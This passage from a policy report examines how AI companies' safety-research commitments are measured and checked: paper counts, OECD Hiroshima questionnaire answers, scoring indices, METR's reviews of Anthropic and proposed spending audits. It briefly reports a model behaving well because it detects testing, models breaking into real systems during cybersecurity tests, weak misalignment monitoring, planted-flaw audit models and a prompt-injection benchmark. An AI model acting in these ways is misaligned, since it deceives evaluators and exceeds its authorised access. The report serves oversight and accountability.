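The largest field, with 31 papers, is close to the training that the invented developer might or might not count as safety research. Without those papers, the three companies' total would fall from 80 to 49, and interpretability's share would rise from 24% to 39%. The map is also out of date, since *AuditBench* alone involved 56 models with planted flaws. The study did not count the companies' other papers, so it cannot show what share of their research was on safety.

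*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, January 2026) tried to estimate the share of safety research from what companies post online, using 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. A Google model read each title and estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then counted only titles with a safety probability above 50% as safety work, without weighting them by that probability. The safety share appeared to fall at Anthropic and rise at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind.

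Finke acknowledges that a post on a company's front page differs from an entry in an index of papers, and that OpenAI seems to have a higher bar for posting than Anthropic. He also acknowledges that the fall at Anthropic might mean only that its product teams had started to post more. Commenters on a second copy of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* raised the more basic problem that the count had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where much of its safety work appears. One also objected that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so no count of public work can give the true share. That objection applies to every study here that calculates a company's safety share from its papers.

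| Count | Period | Whose work | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown | 2017–2022 | Authors worldwide | Safety in a broad sense, including bias | 2% of all AI papers |
| Strauss and colleagues | 2020 to March 2025 | Five companies, six universities | Safety and reliability, before and after release | 16% of company papers, 12% of university papers |
| Delaney and colleagues | 2022 to July 2024 | Three companies | Preventing large-scale misuse and accidents | 80 papers, with no overall total |
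| Finke | Up to 2025 | Three companies | Titles that a model judged to be about safety | Trends only |

The difference between Georgetown's 2% and the companies' 16% does not show that companies care eight times as much about safety as other researchers do. Georgetown's total includes decades-old branches of AI, such as image recognition, in which few people would write a safety paper, while Strauss and colleagues covered only generative AI. Studies also define safety research differently. A 2022 study by OpenAI staff of racial bias in a hiring chatbot would probably count for Georgetown and for Strauss and colleagues, but not for Delaney and colleagues. Comparisons within one study are safer, because any flaws in the method apply to everyone in it.

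### Outcomes

Outcomes are the most relevant thing to measure, because governments want safer systems more than papers or budgets. Possible measures include the hours an expert needs to defeat a safeguard, the share of planted flaws that auditors find, and how often a model gives harmful help.

Outcomes are hard to trace to the research a company funded. Suppose a developer's chatbot gives harmful help in 2% of test attacks, down from 10% a year earlier. The same drop could occur because the developer's own safety teams found a better method, because it copied one that a rival published, or because it set its filter to refuse many more harmless questions.

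Outcome measures also undervalue research that takes years or produces useful negative results. If a developer spent $50 million showing that a promising approach to interpretability doesn't work, no product would become safer that year, but other laboratories could avoid pursuing it.

Companies can make their results look better by choosing favourable tests, for example by reporting only on biology, where safeguards tend to be strongest. They can also train their models on questions like those in the test. And a model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

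Measuring what happens outside the laboratory would avoid some of this, but little research does so. Strauss and colleagues had two AI models sort the papers on testing and evaluation, and only about 15–35% dealt substantively with systems already in use. Outsiders can't easily do this research because the companies hold the conversation logs and reports of safety incidents. Strauss and colleagues propose giving vetted academics limited samples of this data and accredited auditors deeper access.

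Raw incident counts would need adjusting for use. If a chatbot's users grew from 100 million to 300 million while serious incidents rose from 100 to 200, the rate would fall by a third, from 1 per million users to about 0.67. Both the count and the rate matter, because there would be 100 more serious incidents even though the average user would be safer.

Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures together because one measure's strengths can make up for another's weaknesses. The invented developer might publish its safety spending, staff and computing power each year, using the same definitions, alongside results on tests that outsiders chose. If spending fell and the results improved, the company might have become more efficient. If spending tripled and the results stayed flat, the problems might be harder than it expected, or it might have relabelled other work as safety research.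 An outsider would need a list of the actual projects to tell which.

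## What companies report about their own research

The Hiroshima reporting framework is the closest thing to a public list of developers' research projects. The OECD runs this questionnaire on how organisations apply the G7 code of conduct and publishes the answers in full. In the first round, in 2025, Anthropic answered the question on the research commitment in one sentence and Microsoft in roughly 2,000 words.

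### How the questionnaire works

During Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7 governments asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the code. From July to September that year, 20 organisations in 10 countries tested a draft, according to CAIDP. The OECD opened the finished questionnaire on 7 February 2025 and released the first 19 reports in April (OECD, *A milestone in international AI transparency*). Leading AI developers had advised on the design, according to Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025), so companies had some influence over the questions they would later answer.

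The 2025 version had 39 questions, by Brookings' count, in seven sections:

1. Identifying and evaluating risks
2. Managing risks and securing information
3. Public reporting on advanced AI systems
4. Governance and handling of incidents
5. Labelling and tracing AI-generated content
6. Research and investment in safety and societal risks
7. Benefits to people and the world

The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that the whole Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) form takes three to four hours, or about five or six minutes per question, depending on how easily a company can find the information. A company could paste in existing material in that time, but it could hardly calculate what it spends on interpretability.

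According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The organisation attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. The OECD can remove a company from the list if its answers prove inaccurate or it acts differently from what it reported, but somebody else would probably have to discover the problem first. A dated public statement is still useful, because a journalist or a former employee can compare it with what the company did.

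The OECD asks about research in question 6a: "How does your organization advance research and investment related to the following". It then lists security, safety, bias and disinformation, fairness, explainability and interpretability, transparency, and robustness "and/or trustworthiness", which closely matches the list in the G7 code. Because of the "and/or", a company can choose which of these subjects to write about. The OECD doesn't ask how much money, how many researchers or what share of computing power the company devotes to this research.

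### Four answers to question 6a

Anthropic (2025) answered by pointing to five sections of its website, without naming a project. Interpretability appears in none of the five section titles, although Anthropic's interpretability team was already among the best known in the field. The linked page, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, has a section on risk assessments that lists techniques such as regular evaluations and work with outside experts on possible threats. Most of these are closer to testing than to research on new methods.

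Linking to a website avoids repetition and lets a company use one page for several sets of voluntary commitments. But Anthropic can edit the page at any time. Someone who follows the link in 2027 will find the company's 2027 description, which removes much of the value of a dated report.

Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) cites more than 300 papers on responsible AI, without giving the period they cover. It describes research on new AI abilities, emerging risks and misuse, including how government-backed attackers try to use AI, and mentions the AI Safety Fund that Google set up with other developers. Its answer on research does not mention explainability, interpretability or transparency, although Google DeepMind had spent much of the previous year studying sparse autoencoders, an interpretability method. Such an omission is therefore poor evidence that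 a company does no research on a subject.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) follows the OECD's list more closely. OpenAI described work on robustness, interpretability, fairness and misuse, mostly with links to examples, which makes this the easiest of the four answers to check. One of the two interpretability studies dates from May 2023, two months before OpenAI signed the White House commitments. OpenAI also mentioned grants, fellowships and partnerships with academic laboratories, but did not give any recipients or amounts. It did not mention its pledge of 20% of its computing power.

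OpenAI's next answers were worse. Asked in question 6c whether it takes part in projects and investments that advance AI safety and security, OpenAI referred readers to its answer to question 5b, which is mainly about watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated images, video and audio. If the OECD checked only that every question had an answer, it would have had no reason to send this back.

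Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission has by far the longest answer. It describes 13 research collaborations with 24 outside fellows, and a benchmark for attacks in which someone hides instructions in a document that a model reads. It also describes a study in which researchers looked for features inside a model that lead it to refuse requests, then tested whether amplifying them made the model harder to trick. Microsoft presented this study as robustness research, but it is also interpretability research.

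Some of the other work companies report is hard to connect to safety. Microsoft gave several paragraphs to PromptWizard, a tool that writes better prompts for language models, and reported that its average accuracy fell only from 87% to 81.9% when it had 5 examples to learn from instead of 25. The tool makes models cheaper and more useful, but not noticeably safer.

The answer also contains the only sum of money in any of the four, $20 million in cloud-computing credits for an American programme that gives academics access to AI resources. Microsoft had supported 38 projects through it, on subjects including drug discovery, agriculture and personalised education as well as AI safety, so the $20 million can't be treated as a figure for safety research. The credits also probably cost Microsoft less than $20 million to provide.

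| | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Links only | Research areas and one fund | Many, by name | Several, with links |
| Partners | None | Frontier Model Forum | Many, including universities and police forces | None by name |
| Money | None | None | $20 million in credits, for all subjects | None |
| Own research staff | None | None | None | None |
| Results | None | Number of papers | Some findings, number of papers | Through links |
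| Subjects left out | All, except through links | Explainability, interpretability, transparency | None entirely; little on explainability | Explainability |

*The table covers only the answers to question 6a in the 2025 reports.*

Neither Google nor Microsoft gave a budget or headcount for its own research on making AI safe, fair or understandable, though both gave other figures in the same reports. Google reported $120 million for AI education and training and $25 million for organisations using AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals. It also gave the size of the jointly financed AI Safety Fund in its answer to another question. Microsoft mentioned a community of more than 10,000 security researchers, analysts and threat hunters, whose work covers far more than AI.

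### Comparing the reports

In September 2025, the OECD published its own analysis of the first 20 reports, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025). In the accompanying press release, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers were "taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". It also described increasingly sophisticated ways of evaluating risks, including AI tools that help people understand how models behave.

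This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The analysts worked from answers that the OECD had committed not to verify, so they could establish what companies reported but not how well any of it worked. Reporting was also voluntary, so a company with little to show could decline to take part. The analysis is a more reliable guide to which practices companies consider worth mentioning. The OECD also points out that companies can learn from one another's answers, which is useful even if some of the answers are flattering.

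The reports are hard to compare. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) found wide variation in the OECD's results and attributed it partly to the unstructured form. The reports vary even in length. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the annex to a study published by Brookings, lists 23 pages for Amazon, 18 for the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi and 10 for ABEJA, a medium-sized Japanese AI company. Anthropic's report was also 10 pages long, and the OECD's questions took up a good part of it.

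The length of an answer is a poor guide to its quality, as Microsoft's paragraphs on PromptWizard show, but it does reveal how little the common questions achieved. A reader could learn almost nothing from the answers to 6a about how the four developers rank by investment in interpretability.

### Why companies take part

Researchers at the University of Tokyo (2025) interviewed 11 of the companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, NEC and SoftBank, and discussed the results with reporting companies that June. In their slides, they describe the framework as one place to find every company's answers to the same questions. They also note that the voluntary format requires little work and lets companies decide how much to disclose. These advantages partly conflict, because answers are harder to compare when each company decides what to include.

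The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says that participants described several benefits inside their own organisations. This is plausible for a large company, where someone has to collect answers from the legal, security and research teams and may notice disagreements between them.

Reporting also has benefits outside the company. The OECD displays the names and logos of participating organisations on its website. It states that this is not an endorsement, but customers may notice the logo more than the disclaimer. A company can also reuse answers it has prepared for other purposes, and Hersey noted that many of the reports cited European legislation as an influence on how companies govern AI.

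None of these benefits depends on a good answer about research. A company gets the same listing whether it names fifty projects or none.

### The companies' own reports

Microsoft probably took much of its 2025 answer from another document. The answer refers to a "Measurement section earlier in this report", but the OECD's questionnaire has no such section. Elsewhere in the submission, Microsoft said it would publish its second annual Responsible AI Transparency Report the following month.

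Developers describe their research mainly in questionnaire responses and annual reports. Annual reports usually have more room for detail, but the company chooses the subjects as well as what to say about them. It can describe a successful project one year and omit it the next, and readers may never learn whether the project ended.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) announced an alliance with 18 universities on six continents to test AI systems for weaknesses. The number of universities shows how widely Microsoft spread the work, but not how much it spent. Grants of $20,000 each would total $360,000, and grants of $1 million each would total $18 million. The report's introduction also covers training for older adults on AI-enabled scams and better support for languages that are rare in training data. Both are worthwhile, but the training is public education and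 the language support may be ordinary product development.

Google published its latest report in February 2026, and King (2026) announced it in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*. Much of the report (Google, 2026) describes how the company releases products: experts review each launch, the company expands to new languages and regions in phases, and users under 18 get stricter protections. These measures apply existing methods, so a reader interested in the research commitment has to separate them from the research, though they may well help users more in the near term than a research paper would.

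OpenAI has less choice about whether to report. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the agreements that governed OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 require its commercial arm to publish an annual report on progress towards the organisation's mission. The group wrote in September 2026 that the first report was due soon. The report would be a natural place for OpenAI to account for its pledge of computing power, but the mission is broad enough that OpenAI could write about other things instead.

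### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a new version of the questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026. The OECD (2026) says it mainly wanted to attract more organisations, especially small and medium-sized ones. The new form has more boxes to tick and fewer open questions. It sorts organisations into those that train models, those that build applications on them and those that only use them, and recommends questions for each group. It also has new questions about AI agents, systems that can act with some independence.

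The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* keeps the question about research as question 28. Organisations now tick the areas in which they "advance research and investment", and the list of areas has changed.

| Subject in 2025 | Closest box in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Security | Security |
| Safety | Safety |
| Bias and disinformation | Information integrity |
| Fairness | Data quality and representativeness |
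| Explainability and interpretability | Explainability or interpretability |
| Transparency | Transparency |
| Robustness | Robustness or reliability |
| Trustworthiness | None |
| None | System performance and outcomes |

Some of these changes make it easier for a developer to answer the question without doing the research that the G7 code describes. A developer can tick "robustness or reliability" for making its chatbot crash less often, even if it does nothing about deliberate misuse. It can tick "system performance and outcomes", for which the OECD's examples are accuracy and consistency, by improving its product, which every developer does anyway.

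The words "bias" and "fairness" no longer appear in the research question. Unrepresentative data is only one cause of unfairness, and in the earlier hiring example the cause could be managers' biased reviews instead. The OECD does mention fairness elsewhere in the form, for example when it asks how organisations look after their training data. Its launch announcement didn't mention the change, so the reason is unclear.

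After ticking the boxes, a company can describe its main projects in question 28.A. The OECD suggests mentioning dedicated safety teams, funding for research programmes, publications and partnerships, and invites companies to indicate which results they keep private. A company that followed these suggestions would give a much more useful answer than most did in 2025. But the OECD marks only the boxes as compulsory, so a developer with one small interpretability grant and a developer with a large team would tick the same box, and neither would have to describe its work.

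The OECD still does not ask for research spending in the new form. Its one question about costs, which is optional and comes at the end of the third section, asks for the staff time and annual expense of "conducting compliance activities". A company that can estimate what it spends on compliance can probably also estimate what it spends on safety research, so the omission is hard to explain by the difficulty of the calculation alone.

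### Who reported in 2026

By the launch, more than 50 organisations, including Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had pledged to complete the new form. Anthropic was not on the list.

On 30 November 2026, the OECD's table of published reports had 35 entries for 2026, compared with 25 for 2025. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere, NEC, NTT and Fujitsu had reported, and Google appears to have done so too. The OECD published 31 of the 35 reports on 2 October.

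Only about 20 of the organisations that had pledged were in the table. Amazon, Mistral and SoftBank were among those still missing, but they may report later because the OECD accepts submissions at any time. Meta helped develop the original framework but had not reported in either year.

The new version reached different kinds of organisation. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026, including RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris. Fayston Preparatory School in Korea reported in both years. Such organisations may report useful things about how they use AI, but few of them could study the inside of a leading model. A growing number of reports is therefore weak evidence that more developers are meeting the research commitment.

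The OECD has also been relaxed about timing. The framework's rules call for a new report at least every 12 months and allow the OECD to remove organisations that miss this deadline. OpenAI's two reports appeared more than 17 months apart. The OECD was replacing the form during that time, which is a reasonable explanation, and its launch announcement only invited organisations to update their reports annually. Longer gaps would make it harder to notice when a company had dropped a project.

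According to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the OECD planned to use the reports it received by 1 September in its next analysis, but it does not appear to have published that analysis by early December. When it does, the boxes will make it easy to count how many organisations work on each subject, but those counts could mislead. A developer with one tiny project in each of the eight areas would tick more boxes than one that spent $500 million on three of them.

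### Open answers or required figures

There is a good case for letting companies answer in their own words. Participation is voluntary, and a company that disliked a question about money could leave. Respondents also vary so much that a research budget that would be informative for OpenAI would be meaningless for a school. Written answers can include what a total leaves out, such as why a project failed or why a cheap study mattered more than an expensive one.

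Figures would also need a definition of what counts, which the OECD doesn't have. For example, counting the training that makes a model behave well could triple a developer's total. Readers would probably trust the figures too much, since numbers look comparable even when they aren't.

A contributor to the OECD's website defends the voluntary approach by comparing it with the bodies that coordinate the internet, whose voluntary frameworks gradually became standard reference points. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. Companies had a strong reason to follow the internet's technical standards, because otherwise their equipment could not communicate with anyone else's, whereas a developer loses nothing by giving a vague answer about its research.

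The argument for asking developers for figures has become stronger since 2025. The first round tested open-ended answers thoroughly, and the four developers discussed here submitted one set of links, one partial list, one good list without amounts and one very long essay. Replacing open-ended answers with boxes makes them more uniform but removes much of the useful information. Some of the practical objections to figures have also weakened. The new form already separates organisations that train models from everyone else, so the OECD could ask only that group about research spending, without asking the school. Anthropic has already published the share of its research computing power that went to safety in one week of July 2026.

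The OECD could start by asking model developers how many people and what share of their research computing power they assigned to safety over the past year, and what definition of safety they used. Developers could tick a box marked "we do not disclose this", so none would have to reveal a figure or leave the framework, but readers could see who had refused, which they can't now. Keeping the same definition every year would matter more than matching other companies' definitions, because readers could then at least see whether each company's effort was growing.

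The description should be compulsory too. A developer could list its five largest research projects on the subjects in the G7 code, with the result of each and whether it is continuing. The following year, it would have to report on the same five before adding new ones. This would take longer than six minutes, but a company doing the research should already know the answers.

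## How outsiders check the commitment

The OECD publishes companies' answers about their research without checking them. Since 2023, academics, journalists, campaigners and evaluation groups have tried to check whether companies are keeping the commitment. How much they can find out depends mostly on the evidence they can see.

| Form of check | Evidence | What it could establish about research investment |
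|---|---|---|
| Scoring public documents | Papers, blog posts and reports that the company published | That some research on a subject exists |
| Surveying companies | Answers to an outsider's questions | What the company will state about its staff and budget |
| Expert grading | Public documents, survey answers and the graders' own judgement | How good specialists think the research is |
| Review with internal access | Unpublished documents, data and interviews | Whether the company's public account matches its internal one |
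| Audit required by law | Records that the law entitles the auditor to see | Whether a stated amount is correct |

Verification means checking a claim against evidence beyond what the company chose to show. A legal audit can do this, and an internal review can do some of it. The other three depend on what the company decides to publish or answer.

### Scoring public documents

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to check the White House commitments from public documents. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on each. They used only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks and press reports.

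A company scored 1 if the researchers found published evidence that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. A company that did the work privately therefore got the same 0 as one that did nothing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything.

Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 yes-or-no decisions, or 75.6%. If each had said yes at random 53% of the time, they would have agreed on about half the decisions (0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50), so their actual agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The whole team discussed the other 117 decisions until it settled on a score for each. Ambiguous wording in the commitments was a main source of the disagreements.

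The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September.

These totals are a poor measure of research because "advance AI safety research" was one of the 30 indicators and contributed at most 3.3 percentage points. The four indicators on watermarking and related methods contributed up to 13.3 points. Anthropic received full points on all four by default because it made no models that produce images or sound.

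Twelve of the 16 companies received the point for safety research. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir and Stability AI did not. Adobe had done fairness research, but it did not count. Anthropic earned the point by describing several research directions, including mechanistic interpretability. Amazon earned it by developing and sharing tools for adding safeguards, preventing harmful content and running safety evaluations. Some of Amazon's work may have been ordinary product engineering, but the indicator did not separate that from safety research. Any company with at least one suitable project received the full point.

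OpenAI also received the point, seven months after it disbanded its superalignment team. The scoring rules gave a company credit for constructive steps even if its other actions worked against them, and they excluded press reports such as Kahn's account of the missing computing power. OpenAI deserved the point because it had published safety research, but an indicator of this kind cannot detect even a very large cut to such research.

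The sentence on interpretability and robustness against misuse had no indicator of its own, so Anthropic's interpretability work counted only as an example of safety research in general. Wang and colleagues could have used the same search with two more indicators to show readers which signatories had published nothing on interpretability.

Wang and colleagues call all four indicators from Commitment 7 "exceptionally broad and difficult to judge". The commitment's text doesn't specify what counts as satisfactory conduct, so they had to set a minimum standard themselves. For example, they gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They came to doubt whether commitments this general mean much.

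Another recommendation, besides more precise wording, is to match each company's commitments to what it does. The White House did this in its 2024 commitments on sexual images, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties. For research, a developer could promise to study the internals of its own leading model, while a company that mainly supplies training data could promise to study bias in that data.

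They also recommend that companies publish evidence of what they did for each commitment, perhaps six months after signing. These reports should help show whether a company did anything it would not have done otherwise. This matters a lot for research, because a company can "advance ongoing research" by continuing as before. It would be hard for a company to prove that the commitment led to new work, but it could at least list the projects it started after signing.

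The researchers published every score in the study with a reason and a source, so readers can find mistakes. For instance, Palantir's score is 37% in the text but 47% in the table. The difference does not affect the research indicator. The scores are now almost two years old, and nobody appears to have repeated the study.

### Asking the companies

Outsiders can survey companies about work they have not published. In 2024, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, writing for MIT Technology Review, asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, Heikkilä found evidence of investment in safety research but less evidence of progress on sharing information. The replies were brief, and the companies had an incentive to mention their best work.

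The Future of Life Institute sends a survey to the companies in its AI Safety Index. The 2026 version had 34 questions, nine of them on safety practices, frameworks and teams. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

The five companies that answered took the top five places in the index. Companies with better practices may be more willing to answer, but answering also directly helps a company's score, because the institute grades companies partly on whether they answer. Z.ai finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud on a scale that runs to 4.3, so its answers could easily have put it ahead.

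Outsiders could survey each company on how many people and how much computing power it assigns to interpretability. The answers would be more specific than most of those the OECD received, but no more reliable, because outsiders would still have no records to check them against.

### Grades from a panel

For the Summer 2026 edition of the index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. It used model documentation, research papers, benchmark results and the survey. Seven experts then graded each company from A+ to F in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

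Technical safety research is one of four indicators in the area called existential safety, which covers the risk of advanced AI causing a catastrophe for humanity. The others are support for outside safety research, the company's strategy, and its internal monitoring and control of models. Some tests relevant to misuse, such as whether a company protects its safeguards from people who retrain the model, are in the current harms area instead.

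| Company | Overall | Existential safety | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | C |
| Meta | D+ | F | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The experts graded whole areas, so none of the grades is for research alone. Anthropic's D+ could reflect good research and a poor strategy, or mediocre work on both. The written comments add a little detail about research. The institute names technical research as one reason for Anthropic's lead, and reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

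Expert graders can tell a trivial paper from an important one, which a yes-or-no indicator cannot do. But they may also mark a company down because they doubt its approach. Some on this panel questioned the field's reliance on interpretability because "detection is not prevention". That is a reasonable view about safety, but a reviewer who held it could give a poor grade to a developer that spent heavily on interpretability, and that grade would be a bad measure of whether the developer had kept its research commitment.

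The institute itself also draws objections, because it campaigns on AI risk and chooses both the indicators and the reviewers. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Another indicator covers how companies engage with proposed safety regulation. Sneha Revanur, one of the seven reviewers, leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation. A company that does excellent research but opposes the institute's policies could therefore lose marks.

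The first two indicators probably have little effect on the overall grade. They are two of ten in the information-sharing area, so if every area and indicator counted equally, they would make up about 3% of the grade, too little to explain Mistral's last place. But the reviewers choose their own weights, so the effect could be larger or smaller.

The institute publishes the evidence behind its grades, so a sceptic can regrade the companies. But it keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. If six reviewers gave a company a C and a seventh gave it an F, the average would fall from 2.0 to about 1.7, a C-. A future edition could publish the spread of grades without naming reviewers, and could grade technical research separately.

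### Inside the company

METR, the evaluation group that assessed the pace of Anthropic's research, has also reviewed the company's reports on the dangers of its models. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. It divided the argument into claims that a reviewer could examine separately, for example that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities.

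Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, after reading the internal version of Anthropic's report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but that this level was due mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

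Internal access clearly affected one of the outside reviewers' conclusions. They saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and came to think that its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. Someone scoring only public documents would have missed this and probably given the monitoring too much credit.

Their access was still narrow. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report, so they relied on Anthropic's own account of its evidence. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes that did not alter its conclusions.

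An equivalent review of research spending would let an outsider read the company's internal budget summary. The outsider could then catch a press release that contradicted the summary, but could not check whether the summary matched the company's accounts.

METR had much more access for its study of the pace of research, which it published on 5 November. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the study, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and the computing power used for training. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

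The study used headcount and computing power, two of the records needed to check how much Anthropic spends on safety, though it did not cover that spending itself. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. An outside group can therefore draw a firm conclusion from a company's computing data.

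METR also saw how an accurate public statement can mislead readers. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. A developer could report its research budget in the same way. If its internal estimates of the share spent on safety ranged from 3% to 6%, it could announce "up to 6%", and readers who hadn't seen the range wouldn't know that some estimates were half that.

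METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk had been low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

Readers have to take much of this on trust because of Anthropic's redactions. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. That argument is plausible for the causes of a speedup, but much weaker for the share of a budget that goes to safety, which would not show a rival how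 to build anything.

A company can discover problems just by preparing for a review. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no other cases as serious.

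An auditor who checks computing logs by starting from the company's list of relevant jobs will miss any that the company forgot or left out. It would be safer to start from a complete list of the chips the company owns or rents and check what each was doing.

OpenAI has accepted a similar kind of review. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and Apollo planned to have six people work inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask Apollo to remove findings just because they are unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

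thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September. The restriction on interviews would matter in a check of spending, because employees are often the people who know that a "safety" project is really something else. For example, a researcher might tell the assessor that a team changed its name and nothing more. If OpenAI would not confirm this, the assessor would have to find it in the records or report only that the company had declined to confirm a relevant statement.

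All these reviews depend on an invitation from the company, which can choose the reviewer and the subject and need not invite anyone back. A reviewer that hopes to return may soften its criticism, although METR's harsh words about the August report suggest that this is not inevitable.

### Audits required by law

A law can give an auditor a right to a company's records even if the company objects to the auditor, and it can penalize false answers. No current AI law appears to use these powers to check research spending. Even Illinois's yearly audits would cover research only if a company had included it in its published framework.

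Financial auditors check only the total that a listed company spends on research and development, but governments can inspect the costs in more detail. American companies that claim the federal research tax credit must show which wages, supplies and rented computing went into qualifying research, and the tax authority can challenge their claims. The definition of qualifying research causes frequent disputes, but the system works well enough for thousands of companies to use it. These companies gain by calling more of their work research, so their incentive to exaggerate is similar to that of AI developers reporting on this commitment.

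### Designing an audit of research spending

A workable audit would start with categories that every company uses. Each project would go in one category, according to its main purpose, so that no dollar counts twice. The company could mention a second subject in the project's description.

Consider again the invented developer that spends $10 billion a year on AI research, including $360 million on its safety teams and $800 million on training its model to behave well. Its report might look like this:

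| Category | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and explainability | $120 million | 1.2% |
| Robustness against misuse | $90 million | 0.9% |
| Security | $40 million | 0.4% |
| Bias, fairness and disinformation | $30 million | 0.3% |
| Other safety research | $80 million | 0.8% |
| **All research covered by the commitment** | **$360 million** | **3.6%** |
| Training the model to behave well | $800 million | 8.0% |
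| All other AI research and development | $8,840 million | 88.4% |

The separate line for training lets readers decide whether to count it. Running filters and monitoring customers are operating costs, so the company would report them outside the table. If another project advances safety and capabilities equally, the company could follow Anthropic's rule and count it as capability work.

The denominator would be everything the company spent on AI research and development in its financial year, including staff, computing power and failed projects. A company such as Google would leave out its research on phones. Computing power, including any the company gave to academics, would count at what it cost the company, so that nobody could increase the total by using list prices. Computing used by AI agents would count towards the project they worked on.

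An accounting firm can trace payments but may not know whether a project is interpretability research, so it would need to work with an evaluation group such as METR, which can judge the research but has less experience with invoices. Together they would compare the reported spending total with the company's audited accounts, and the computing logs with suppliers' bills and a list of the company's own chips. If the logs accounted for only 90% of the computing power, the auditors would report the other 10% as unexplained.

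They would then examine a sample of the safety projects. Auditors often sample by value, which makes a $20 million project twenty times as likely to be selected as a $1 million one. For each selected project, they would read the team's original request for computing power, look at what the project produced and talk to some of the staff. If the team had asked for the computing power to improve coding scores, a safety label added a year later would be hard to justify.

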